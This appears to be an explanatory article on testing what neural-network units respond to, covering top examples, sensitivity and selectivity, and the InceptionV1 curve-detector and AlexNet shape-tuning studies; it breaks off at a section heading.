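# Testing what a network unit responds to with synthetic stimuli and targeted input edits

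## Why top examples cannot settle what a unit responds to

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many internal numbers in successive layers. Much interpretability research tries to identify which property of the input makes a given number large, such as the presence of a curve, a legal term, or a dog's head. Researchers usually start with a guess, which they form by collecting the inputs that make the number largest and looking for what those inputs share. They then test the guess with methods borrowed from visual neuroscience. They draw or write inputs to have the property, or edit real inputs to add or remove it, and measure what happens to the number.

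### Units, activations and top examples

A unit is any single internal quantity of a network that a researcher reads, and its value on a given input is its activation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word just as broadly, for any function that takes an input and returns one number. The simplest unit is a neuron. InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet, repeats each calculation at every position of the image, so *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes a neuron (the calculation at one position) from a channel (the same calculation across all positions). Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In these models, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one intermediate dimension of a layer's feed-forward part and counts it as active when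 its activation is positive.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cat legs. Researchers try to get round this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rebuild one layer's activations from a few active parts. In the formulation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, with the letters simplified, the SAE takes the layer's list of activations h and computes

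f = σ(Eh + b)

and then rebuilds the layer as

ĥ = Df + d.

Training sets the values of E, D, b and d, and the function σ helps keep most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one SAE feature. The matching column of D is that feature's direction, the pattern it adds to the rebuilt layer when active. A single SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), and nobody has a list of their correct meanings.

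To form a hypothesis about a unit, a researcher runs a dataset through the network, ranks the inputs by the unit's activation and keeps the highest as top examples. A person, or now more often a language model, then writes a phrase that covers them. Feldhus and Kopf give an example with sentences about childhood memories, an appreciation of science and a rewarding career, which a model labels "Personal experiences or opinions". Researchers have applied this method to millions of SAE features, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) collects complaints that the labels are too broad, inaccurate or too vague to tell one feature from another. A label is useful as a hypothesis only if it is precise enough to predict the unit's activation on new inputs.

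### The clock and the curve

Many of the images that most excite one neuron in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 show clocks. Someone who saw only those images could reasonably call the neuron a clock detector. Olah and colleagues argue that the neuron belongs to a family that responds to curved lines, each member to its own orientation. A round clock has a curved rim, so the round clocks among the top examples support both readings equally.

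The table below illustrates the problem with invented counts, which make the tie neater than it is for the real neuron.

| What the image shows | Among the top 100 examples | Active out of 100 new images, if the unit responds to clocks | Active out of 100 new images, if the unit responds to curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with a curved rim | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| Clock without curves | 0 | 95 | 5 |
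| Curve without a clock | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Neither | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Both labels account for 92 of the top 100, and the rows that could separate them are empty. Someone who favours "clock" can explain this by saying that the dataset has hardly any square clocks, while someone who favours "curve" can say that a clock's rim excites the unit more than a plain arc does. The second explanation may be partly right, since Olah and colleagues note that curve neurons respond slightly more when there are lines perpendicular to the curve, such as the minute marks on a dial.

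New inputs can distinguish "clock" from "curve" if they contain only one of the two, such as a digital clock with straight-sided numerals or the rim of a plate. At the invented rates, a digital clock is 19 times as likely to activate the unit under "clock" as under "curve" (0.95 against 0.05). Another round clock is equally likely to activate it under both, so it doesn't help to choose between them, and most of a thousand further top examples from the same dataset would be round clocks.

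If the unit responds to curves, then the clock is a confound, a property that varies with the concept and could itself explain the response. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". In *Feature Visualization*, for example, an image optimised to excite one InceptionV1 channel looked like the top of a dog's head. Further optimised images suggested that the channel responded to fur texture instead, and the photographs that activated it included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

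The same problem occurs in language models. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature whose published label is "third-person singular verbs". The feature actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, but the feature stays inactive on texts written to fit the label.

A larger or more varied dataset helps but does not fully solve this problem. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), researchers searched several datasets for the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. For many neurons, each dataset gave a consistent, readable pattern, but the pattern changed from one dataset to the next. The researchers attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to common text datasets each covering only a small part of possible English. They recommend using several datasets,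 which would catch some wrong labels. But some combinations, like a clock with no curve in it, are rare in every dataset, and making one seems simpler than waiting for one to turn up.

### Four predictions

Making inputs to order requires knowing what the hypothesis predicts about them. For any change to an input, define

edit effect = activation on the edited input − activation on the original input.

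If a concept really drives the unit, and does not merely accompany whatever does, four things should follow.

1. Adding the concept raises activation. The test is a targeted edit, a change to a natural input that is meant to alter one property and leave the rest as it was: for instance, painting an arc onto a photograph of a brick wall. Where no natural input will take the edit, the experimenter can draw or write a synthetic stimulus from scratch and compare it with a version that lacks the concept.
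2. Removing the concept lowers activation. This calls for a targeted edit in the opposite direction, such as squaring off the rim of a clock while keeping its hands.
3. Varying the concept by degree changes activation by degree. The test is a tuning curve, a plot of activation against one property that the experimenter varies in steps. The hypothesis has to fix the shape beforehand. A unit that prefers one orientation should peak there and fall away on both sides, so a steady climb would count against it.
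4. Changing anything else leaves activation alone. Here the experimenter needs matched controls, inputs that share the likely confounds with the test inputs but lack the concept, along with edits that alter a confound and keep the concept.

The edit effect should therefore be positive for an addition, negative for a removal and close to zero for an irrelevant change. A single photograph can now help distinguish "clock" from "curve". Erasing the hands and numerals but keeping the rim should lower activation substantially if the unit responds to clocks, and hardly at all if it responds to curves. For text, the fourth prediction leads to counterexamples like those in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), which either add the suspected cue without the concept or keep the concept and change the wording.

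A hypothesis can pass some of these tests and fail others. If the neuron for cat faces and car fronts is labeled just "cat face", adding a cat's face should raise its activation and removing the face should lower it, as the label predicts. But adding a car front should also raise its activation, which the label doesn't predict. Similarly, if a unit activates only when a curve and a dark background appear together, removing the curve from a dark photograph stops it from activating, but adding a curve to a bright photograph has no effect.

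InceptionV1's neurons end in a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. An activation of zero cannot fall further, so a removal test has to begin with an input on which the unit is active. An addition test can also miss a concept's effect if the value before ReLU starts so far below zero that it is still negative after the concept raises it.

The fourth prediction is the hardest to test, because "anything else" covers an unlimited number of possibilities. The experimenter tests the confounds that seem most likely, and a pass rules out only those.

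### Sensitivity and selectivity

Edit effects concern pairs of inputs. Two further quantities describe a whole collection of them, once the researcher has chosen a threshold above which the unit counts as active:

sensitivity = (inputs with the concept that activate the unit) ÷ (all inputs with the concept)

selectivity = (inputs with the concept that activate the unit) ÷ (all inputs that activate the unit)

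Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy example to show why an explanation should be tested for both sensitivity (the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit) and selectivity (the share of activating inputs that fit the label). Their dataset has six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit activates on the three pets. The label "pet" scores 1 on both measures. "Dog" has a sensitivity of 1 but a selectivity of 2/3, while "animal" has a selectivity of 1 but a sensitivity of 3/6. Asking people whether the top examples fit the label, which Oikarinen and colleagues call perhaps the most common way to evaluate an explanation, measures only selectivity, so "animal" scores as well as "pet".

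Top examples cannot reveal low sensitivity because the researcher picks them for high activation, which leaves out every input that has the concept but gets no response. If a thousand more bears were added to the toy dataset and the unit responded to none of them, the top examples would still be the same three pets, but the sensitivity for "animal" would drop from 3 in 6 to 3 in 1,006. To detect that drop, the researcher has to collect inputs by whether they contain the concept, without looking at the activation first.

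Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a real case in AlexNet, another image classifier. They recorded its activations on 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that most activated one unit, 59 showed monarch butterflies. The unit easily meets the criterion of earlier researchers, who called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images fitted one label. But the collection held 1,241 monarchs, so the top 60 included only about 5% of them (a sensitivity of 0.05), and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

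The sensitivity of 0.05 is low partly because only 60 images were counted, too few to cover 1,241 butterflies. Lowering the threshold doesn't support the label either. If any activation above zero counts, sensitivity rises to about 94%, but some 120,000 images qualify and selectivity falls to roughly 1%. Part of that fall comes from monarchs being rare in the collection (about one photograph in 580), and the same unit would look more selective on a dataset with more butterflies. A selectivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and the dataset.

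SAE features can have the same defect. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found that 82 of 1,347 features whose explanations scored well had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less on newly written text.

Papers use conflicting names for these quantities. Gale and colleagues treat the activation as a prediction of the label, so they call the share of active images that show the concept "precision". Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the activation, so they call the same share "recall".

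### Changing the input and changing the unit

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence about networks using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung is association, where a researcher sees that two things occur together. The next is intervention, where the researcher changes one thing and sees whether the other changes. The highest is counterfactual claims about what would have happened in a particular instance. Top examples belong on the lowest rung. Joshi and colleagues also put machine-written explanations there, even those that correctly predict activations on text the explainer never saw, because a confound can predict activations too.

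Editing an input gives stronger evidence than observation because it is an intervention. In this setting, a curve causes a unit's activation if changing only the curve in the input changes the activation. Such experiments are unusually easy with networks because a network can process the same photograph with and without the curve, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. The remaining doubt is whether the edit changed only the curve.

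Researchers can also intervene on the unit by setting its activation to a chosen value and observing the model's output. This shows how the unit affects the model's behaviour, but not what makes the unit active. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore tests each description against both the inputs that trigger the feature and the text the model writes when researchers amplify it.

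The inputs that activate a feature often don't match its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 SAE features from every layer of two Gemma 2 language models. They gave each feature an input score, for how well the tokens that activate it match the tokens its direction favours, and an output score, for how far amplifying it makes the model produce those favoured tokens. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were high mainly in early layers and output scores in late ones. One feature that activates on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and when the researchers amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated the word "school". Both scores were low in the middle layers. *From Input to Output* (2026) also finds that the inputs that activate a middle-layer feature don't reliably predict its effect on the output.

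## Curve detectors tested with drawn curves and angles

The InceptionV1 neuron with all the clocks among its top examples is number 379 in layer mixed3b, or 3b:379. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published a detailed study of this neuron and nine others like it. They tested the neurons with rotated photographs, drawn curves and drawn angles. Later researchers have reused the drawings and the plots.

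At the time, researchers disagreed about whether single neurons respond to anything a person could name. Some had reported neurons for eyes, heads and cars. According to Olah and colleagues in *Zoom In*, others argued that networks mostly pick up texture or patterns people cannot perceive, and that researchers had misread the supposed eye and head neurons. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves as a case that might persuade the sceptics. Most researchers already accepted that a network's first layer contains filters for oriented edges, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the input for the team to trace every connection back to the pixels. InceptionV1 was trained only to sort photographs into categories, not to find curves.

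Each of the ten neurons responds most to curves of one orientation, meaning the direction in which the arc bulges. Orientation covers the full 360 degrees because an arc, unlike a straight line, looks different when rotated by 180 degrees. According to Olah and colleagues, the neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels.

### Four claims about ten neurons

The 2020 study separated four claims that people may be making when they say a neuron detects curves. A reader can accept some of these claims while doubting others.

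| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve itself drives the neuron, and not something that tends to accompany curves | Images optimised to excite the neuron, and breakdowns of which earlier neurons excited it on a given photograph |
| Generality | The neuron responds to curves of many radii, largely regardless of colour, brightness and texture | Drawn curves |
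| Purity | The neuron has no important second function | Photographs labelled by hand across the whole range of activation, with the same breakdowns |
| Family | The ten neurons together cover every orientation | Rotated photographs and drawn curves |

Some of these claims can be true of a neuron when others are false. For example, a neuron that responded only to thin black arcs on white paper would be causal and pure but not general.

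To show causality, the team relied first on feature visualisation, in which a program starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. The result was always a curve, even when the team added a term that rewarded different kinds of image. Olah and colleagues call this a causal link because everything in the finished image is there to raise the activation. That seems right, but the finished image is extreme, and the neuron could behave differently on the moderate stimuli it usually receives. The drawn curves are arguably more direct evidence of causality than the table suggests, because a bare arc comes without a clock, a wheel or anything else that might accompany curves in photographs.

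### What photographs showed

The team began with ordinary images from ImageNet, the collection used to train InceptionV1. Before ReLU, the average value of 3b:379 is about −200, and the neuron is active in only 11% of cases. Among those cases, frequency falls exponentially as activation rises, so strong activations are much rarer than weak ones.

The researchers then sampled images at random from different activation levels and ordered them by level. The images with the highest activations had curves like the one in the neuron's feature visualisation. Weakly positive images had imperfect curves, perhaps too flat or slightly turned. Images near zero had straight lines or no arc, and some had curves about 45 degrees off the preferred orientation. The images with the most negative values before ReLU had curves turned further than that. A curve that faces the wrong way therefore lowers the neuron's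 value rather than having no effect.

Anyone who knows which images activated a neuron may start to see curves in them. To guard against this, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation 100 units wide, and each image went into one of four groups:

- Curve: an arc close to the neuron's preferred orientation that crosses most of the image.
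- Imperfect curve: a similar arc with at least one clear defect, such as an angle that interrupts it.
- Opposing curve: an arc more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.
- Unrelated: no curve.

The labels separated well by activation, with curves at the highest activations and opposing curves at the lowest. But many images in which Cammarata had seen no suitable curve still activated the neuron.

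One possible reason is that the labels were wrong. After hundreds of images of arcs, Cammarata began to see afterimages, and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. The team therefore checked the images in another way. Before ReLU, the neuron's value z is a weighted sum of the activations h in the layer below, plus a constant:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Each product wᵢhᵢ is one earlier neuron's contribution on that image, and researchers call the list of products an attribution. The team generated pictures that excite the earlier neurons according to these contributions, and many of the pictures showed subtle curves that the labels had missed. The team concluded that in such cases 3b:379 detects curves better than a person.

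The earlier neurons that feed 3b:379 mostly detect lines and simpler curves, so a picture made to excite them will probably look curved whatever the photograph contained. The pictures show that the neuron's usual inputs were responsible for its response, which is evidence against a hidden second cause such as a particular colour. They are weaker evidence that a person seeing the photograph for the first time would find a curve in it.

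### Why 55% and no precision-recall curve

The labelled sample contained as many strongly activating images as weakly activating ones, although strong activations are rare in the dataset. To describe the dataset, the team had to weight each activation band by how often it occurs. After this weighting, strong activations nearly vanish from the plot, and most of the images labelled as curves are in the range where the neuron responds weakly or not at all, because that range contains far more images.

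For this reason the study gives no precision-recall curve, which plots selectivity against sensitivity as the threshold for "active" changes. Suppose, for example, that out of a million images the neuron is strongly active on 2,000, all of which show real curves, and inactive on 890,000, none of which contain suitable curves. If a labeller mistakenly marks 1% of the inactive images as curves, that adds 8,900 false curves. Leaving aside the weakly active images, the measured sensitivity is then 2,000 out of 10,900, or about 18%, even though the neuron missed no real curves.

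The team used a different measure, the contribution to expected activation. The expected activation is the neuron's average over the dataset, and the measure asks what share of that average comes from images with a given label:

share of label c = Σ a · p(a) · P(c | a) ÷ Σ a · p(a)

Here a is an activation level after ReLU, p(a) is how often that level occurs in the dataset, and P(c | a) is the fraction of images at that level that have the label. The sums run over all levels. An image with an activation of 200 counts twenty times as much as one with an activation of 10, and an image that leaves the neuron inactive adds nothing. If a neuron has an activation of 10 on a hundred images and 200 on five others, each group contributes half of the total, even though the second group contains fewer than 5% of these images.

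By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379, a figure the team considers conservative. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by accident. The purity claim depends on how much of the remaining 45% each explanation covers, which is unclear. The measure also assumes that an activation matters in proportion to its size, which may not be true in later layers. Some layers use max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a neighbourhood, so strong activations would matter more there than the measure assumes.

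Another drawback of photographs is that a single crop may contain several curves. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) studied 3b:379 again, separately summing the positive and negative contributions from the layer below for images from ImageNet's validation set. Images with mostly positive contributions showed curves in one orientation, and images with mostly negative contributions showed curves facing the opposite way, as in the 2020 study. Patches of plain colour had almost no contributions of either kind. Some images had large amounts of both, and in one group of these, an exciting curve lay in one part of the crop and an inhibiting curve in another. Such a crop can contain a perfect curve and still leave the neuron inactive, which would count as a failure in a simple tally even though the neuron responded to each curve as the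 hypothesis predicts.

### Rotating photographs

The first controlled test changed only orientation. Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that activate one of the curve neurons, rotated them in steps, and recorded the responses of the whole family of curve neurons at each step. Plotted together, these responses form a joint tuning curve. Each neuron's activation forms a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's activation falls, another's rises.

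Rotating a photograph doesn't change its object, colours or texture. A neuron that responded to brushed metal would keep responding as the photograph turned, so a steep drop in activation is evidence against that kind of explanation. The drop is unlikely to occur merely because tilted photographs are unusual inputs, since the same tilted photograph strongly activates another neuron in the family.

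Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, put the family claim into an equation. Let f(x) be the list of the ten activations at one position in image x, and let g be a rotation that carries one neuron's preferred orientation to the next neuron's. Then, at least approximately,

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

On the left, g rotates the image, and on the right, it moves each activation to the next neuron in the list. Rotating the image therefore has the same effect as renaming the neurons. With ten perfectly spaced neurons, one step would be 36 degrees. The paper also finds this symmetry in the weights between layers. Earlier curve neurons excite late curve neurons with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite one, and the spatial pattern of the weights rotates with the orientation.

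### Drawing curves on a grid

The team wrote a program to draw curves because photographs do not come with labels for the orientation and radius of every curve in them, and a researcher can change only a few things about a photograph without spoiling it. The approach came from experiments on biological neurons. The program had two main settings, orientation and curvature. The researchers drew a curve for each combination on a fine grid, ran every drawing through InceptionV1, and coloured each grid point by the activation of 3b:379. In the heatmap, orientation varies from left to right, and the curves go from nearly straight at the top to tightly bent at the bottom.

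The best drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and they had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in the neuron's feature visualisation. Gorton (2024) repeated the experiment in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* and also reports activations in standard deviations, to show how unusual such a strong reaction is. The usual tables for converting standard deviations into probabilities don't apply here, because they assume a normal distribution and the activations of 3b:379 have a much longer tail. A plain line drawing is also unlike anything in the dataset, so a huge response to it should be interpreted with some care.

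The region of strong activation in the heatmap is a triangle, narrow at the top and wide at the bottom. The geometry of arcs explains this shape. An arc of length L on a circle of radius r turns through L/r radians, so an arc 120 pixels long turns through about 115 degrees if the radius is 60 pixels, but only about 29 degrees if the radius is 240 pixels. The tighter arc contains a wider range of orientations, so it can rotate further before no part of it matches the orientation that activates the neuron. A complete circle contains every orientation, and rotating it changes nothing. A curve detector should therefore produce this triangle, and a researcher could have worked out its shape before running the test.

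The inside of the triangle has streaks, or "wisps", where a barely visible change in orientation or curvature changes the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers took this as a sign that the neurons are fragile, and they saw the same thing as early as the edge filters in InceptionV1's second layer. They expected worse fragility outside their grid, because varying only orientation and curvature covers a tiny part of the ways pixels can change.

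The wisps make a small test less trustworthy, because with only one curve and one control, the result could depend on whether the curve landed on a bright streak or a dark one. A fine grid protects against this, since the triangle is clear despite the streaks. The wisps also limit the general description of the unit as one that "responds to curves that face this way". That description predicts the average response to a set of similar drawings quite well, but it doesn't explain why the responses to two nearly identical drawings differ so much.

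The team also filled in the shapes and changed their colours. The neurons still responded, which agrees with what tests with photographs had suggested about lighting and colour. However, the neurons' feature visualisations have strongly contrasting hues on the two sides of the curve, and Olah and colleagues say that the neurons respond more strongly when the two sides differ in colour. Both findings can be true if the neurons need some contrast across the boundary but the particular colours hardly matter.

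### Angles as the rival hypothesis

The heatmaps also showed that the curve neurons tolerate a wide range of radii and, at the extreme, respond partly to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. A straight edge can count as a curve of infinite radius, but the neurons could equally be responding to any shape that points the right way. The team could not draw every possible shape, so it chose angles, meaning two straight lines that meet at a corner. An angle can point in the same direction as an arc without being curved.

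The researchers drew angles over a grid like the one for curves. Two lines of activation, meeting at one point, replaced the filled triangle. Along each line, one arm of the angle matched the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve. Activation was strongest where the lines met and the whole angle most resembled the preferred curve. The researchers then drew a series of shapes between angles and curves, rounding the corner a little more each time. With each step, the strongest activation rose and the gap between the two lines filled in, until the triangle returned.

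The neuron's activation rose steadily as the sharp corner was rounded into a smooth arc, so the neuron does not respond equally to every shape pointing the right way. The result also suggests that it responds to more than a single edge at the right tilt, because the activation peaks where both arms fit. One well-placed arm still activates the neuron to some extent, and straight edges and corners are common in photographs, so they may account for many of the weak activations there. The study treats these responses as a natural by-product of how the network detects curves, not as a second function.

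The angle experiment doesn't rule out every other explanation. For example, the neuron might add up short edges that lie along an arc, whether or not they join into a smooth line. Rounding a corner puts more edges in the right places, so the neuron's response would rise under either explanation. The researchers think the network builds the neuron in a similar way. Arcs and angles can't distinguish the two explanations, but an arc made of widely spaced dashes might.

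Curve neurons also respond to lines perpendicular to the curve, which one would not predict from the word "curve" alone. The researchers call this extra response combing, and they found it in many models, including ones trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. It may arise because real curves often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel, or because it helps the neurons detect fur. It could also be a side effect of a convenient way to wire up a curve detector. The researchers did not determine which explanation is right. Combing is a weak preference, so it hardly undermines the purity claim, but a description meant to predict the neuron's response to a bicycle wheel would have to include it.

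Olah and colleagues concede that the combined evidence, including the tests with angles, does not rule out a second kind of stimulus, but they conclude that any such stimulus must be rare or cause weaker activations. This claim is narrower than "the neuron detects curves and nothing else" and fits the experiments better.

### Radial tuning curves and the gaps between neurons

Heatmaps take up a lot of space, and the team wanted to compare curve neurons across four layers, so Cammarata devised a more compact plot called the radial tuning curve. It shows the orientation of the drawn curve as the direction from the centre and the neuron's activation as the distance from the centre. A neuron tuned to a single orientation appears as one petal, and a complete family of neurons looks like a flower.

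To plot a unit's response by orientation, a researcher has to combine its activations for all drawings with the same orientation into a single number. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which applies the method to a different kind of network, takes the unit's highest activation anywhere in each image, then the highest across all images with the same angle. This makes the plot easy to read, but a unit that responds at only one radius can have the same petal as a unit that responds at many. Where activations vary erratically, as they do in the wisps, the maximum also reflects only the drawing that activates the unit most at each angle.

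In the plots, curve neurons in the third convolutional layer respond mainly to one range of orientations, with a weaker "echo" 180 degrees away. Neurons in the next layer, mixed3a, still have echoes. The ten in mixed3b have none, so each appears as a single petal.

However, the petals in the plot for mixed3b leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom, which somewhat weakens the claim that the ten neurons cover every orientation. The team pointed out that mixed3b also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations and help to fill the gaps. Gorton later used a sparse autoencoder to find more curve features in the same layer, some of which also fall in the gaps.

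Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, suggest a reason why ten neurons were never going to line up perfectly. Cammarata is one of the authors. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns small groups of directions, called blocks, in place of single directions. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation. The researchers then swept drawn curves through the full circle, following the 2020 procedure, and recorded the block's contribution m to the layer's activations at each orientation θ. They broke the result down into waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

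m(θ) = c + Σ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The wave with k = 1 accounts for 59% of the variance and distinguishes all orientations. The wave with k = 2 accounts for 18% and is the same for a curve and for that curve rotated by 180 degrees. The wave with k = 3 accounts for 12% and repeats every 120 degrees. Enough waves added together can fit any pattern, so Fel and colleagues compared the block with a random baseline and found that the concentration of variance in the first three waves was far from random.

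On this view, the layer represents orientation continuously, and each of the ten neurons responds to one part of that range. The tuning curve of 3b:379 is still valid, but the claim about the family has to be interpreted differently. The gaps now seem to reflect which parts of the range happen to have their own neuron, and the layer as a whole may have no gap.

### A curve detector that responds to cups

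Layer mixed4a, which comes after mixed3b, also contains units that respond to drawn curves. One of them, 4a:406, had a radial tuning curve like that of a detector for upward-facing curves, but with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. From the drawings alone, it would have looked like a curve detector with slightly messy tuning.

The team then looked at the photographs that activate 4a:406 and found the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. They concluded that the unit is better described as a detector of circles tilted in three dimensions. That may also explain the extra angles, because the rim of a cup seen at a slant is an ellipse, which contains arcs facing several directions.

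The drawings misled because they contained only curves. Any unit that responds to part of a curve will produce some pattern on a grid of orientation and curvature, and the grid doesn't vary whether the curve belongs to an object such as a cup. For 3b:379, the photographs would have misled instead, since they suggest that the unit detects clocks, and the drawings correct that impression. Photographs can reveal properties that nobody thought to vary when designing drawings to test a hypothesis. Cammarata and colleagues admit that deciding whether a unit in this layer detects an abstract shape or a physical object is partly a matter of judgement, since this is where the network moves from shapes to objects.

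### Rebuilding the neurons by hand

The tests described so far mostly measure how the neuron's output changes with its input. In a second study, *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network computes the response and then tried to build the same mechanism themselves. In their account, edge filters in the early layers combine into rough lines, the rough lines combine into proper lines and small curves, and these combine into the curve neurons of mixed3b. At each stage, a neuron gets positive weights from earlier neurons whose preferred edges or lines lie along the shape it detects.

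Chris Olah then built an artificial version without copying InceptionV1's weights. His slide talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes it as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, in which a small Python program set the weights. A short program can set the network's roughly 50,000 parameters because most of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, so a rule for one orientation works for the others.

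To compare the two networks, the researchers showed both the same drawn curves. The artificial neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations. In the first study, the researchers had used the drawings to test a description of what the neuron responds to, while in the second they used them to test a theory of how it produces that response.

The match shows that the proposed method can produce the observed pattern on drawn curves. But a quite different curve detector might also produce a triangle on the same grid, so the match alone doesn't establish that InceptionV1 uses only this method. The case for the method therefore depends on both the match and the weights, which the researchers had read directly. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Some of these may affect the detectors' behaviour,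 since the artificial network doesn't handle changes of colour and texture as the original does. Simple drawings alone would not have revealed that difference.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda regards the pair of studies as a "gold standard" for the field. He also warns, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, that many of the techniques will not carry over to other cases. One obstacle is time, since Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week for the curve neurons and spent months on them. A more fundamental obstacle is that curves are unusually convenient to test, because a program can draw one from two numbers. For a neuron that responds to dog heads, Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to make pictures from different angles, but acknowledge that such tests take far more effort for abstract features.

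## Tuning curves for other units in vision and language models

The curve drawings of 2020 adapted a technique from neurophysiology, in which researchers show an animal many simple shapes that differ in known ways and record how strongly a neuron fires. In 2001 Pasupathy and Connor used it to study V4, an area midway along the monkey brain's visual pathway. They drew 51 closed outlines and rotated each to as many as eight angles, which gave 362 shapes. Many V4 neurons responded to a particular curvature at a particular place on the outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left.

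### The 362 shapes in AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed the same shapes to AlexNet, which had learned only from photographs. They also borrowed the V4 hypothesis, which describes each point on an outline by two numbers. One is its curvature c, from −1 for a hollow to +1 for a sharp point, and the other is its angular position a around the centre of the shape. The unit's preference for such a point is

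g(c, a) = exp(−(c − c₀)² / 2s²) × exp(−(a − a₀)² / 2t²)

where c₀ and a₀ are the preferred values, and s and t set how quickly the response falls away from them. Each factor is a bell-shaped tuning curve. Because the formula multiplies them, a sharp point in the wrong place scores close to zero, and so does a gentle bulge in the right place.

For each unit, the researchers found the formula values that best predicted its responses, then calculated the correlation r between predicted and actual responses. The best fit for Conv2-113, a unit in AlexNet's second layer, was a preference for sharp points at the upper left. Its r was 0.78, so the formula accounts for about 61% of the variation in the unit's responses. The eight shapes that excited the unit most all have such a point.

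From the second layer on, the formula fit the median AlexNet unit somewhat better than the median of 109 V4 neurons. This comparison favors AlexNet, because real neurons fire irregularly and the noise lowers r. After a correction for noise, the V4 median was higher than that of any AlexNet layer. The figures also exclude units that responded to far fewer shapes than V4 neurons do. About 13% of AlexNet's units responded to none of the 362 shapes, so the test cannot show what those units respond to.

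A formula this flexible might fit almost anything, so Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes and refitted the formula. The correlation was below 0.07 for 99% of units after shuffling, and above 0.07 for 99% of units with the real responses. They also tested a copy of AlexNet with random weights, in which about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, although none had a correlation near those of the best units in the trained network. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned anything about curvature.

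Conv2-113 passed these checks, but "responds to a sharp point at the upper left of an object" was a poor description. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87% of its maximum strength overall, but to different shapes, and the correlation with its responses at the centre was near zero. The photographs that excited it most contained lines at one orientation, whether or not the lines belonged to the edge of an object. Shapes with a point at the upper left have long edges that run towards the point, and those edges probably provided the line that the unit responded to.

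Units in the middle layers fitted the description better. One responded to the lower edges of light objects, particularly dogs' paws, and another to wolf ears and steeples. In the last layers, the drawings captured only part of what drives the units. For the ten units in each layer that most resembled V4 neurons, the researchers compared responses to the best photograph and the best shape. The photograph produced about twice as strong a response as the shape in layers two to four, and more than eight times as strong a response in the final layer, where each unit stands for a category such as "red wolf" or "ping-pong ball". Colour and texture presumably account for much of the difference.

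*eLife* published the reviewers' objections with replies from Pospisil and colleagues. The reviewers found the analysis solid but thought the results were almost inevitable. They argued that earlier work had shown that object borders matter to vision, and that units in networks like AlexNet should be expected to tolerate shifts in position because these networks apply the same filters everywhere in the image. They also doubted that the results would help in designing new experiments or models.

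The authors answered that neuroscientists have no agreed account of V4, so nobody could have predicted a match at the level of single units, and a failure to match would have seemed just as unsurprising afterwards. They also had direct evidence that the architecture alone does not produce the tolerance to shifts, because units in the untrained network, which has the same architecture, tolerated shifts much less well. Their reply about shifts seems convincing. The complaint about novelty is harder to settle, but it hardly affects how useful the shapes are for testing what a unit responds to.

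### Curve features that fill the gaps

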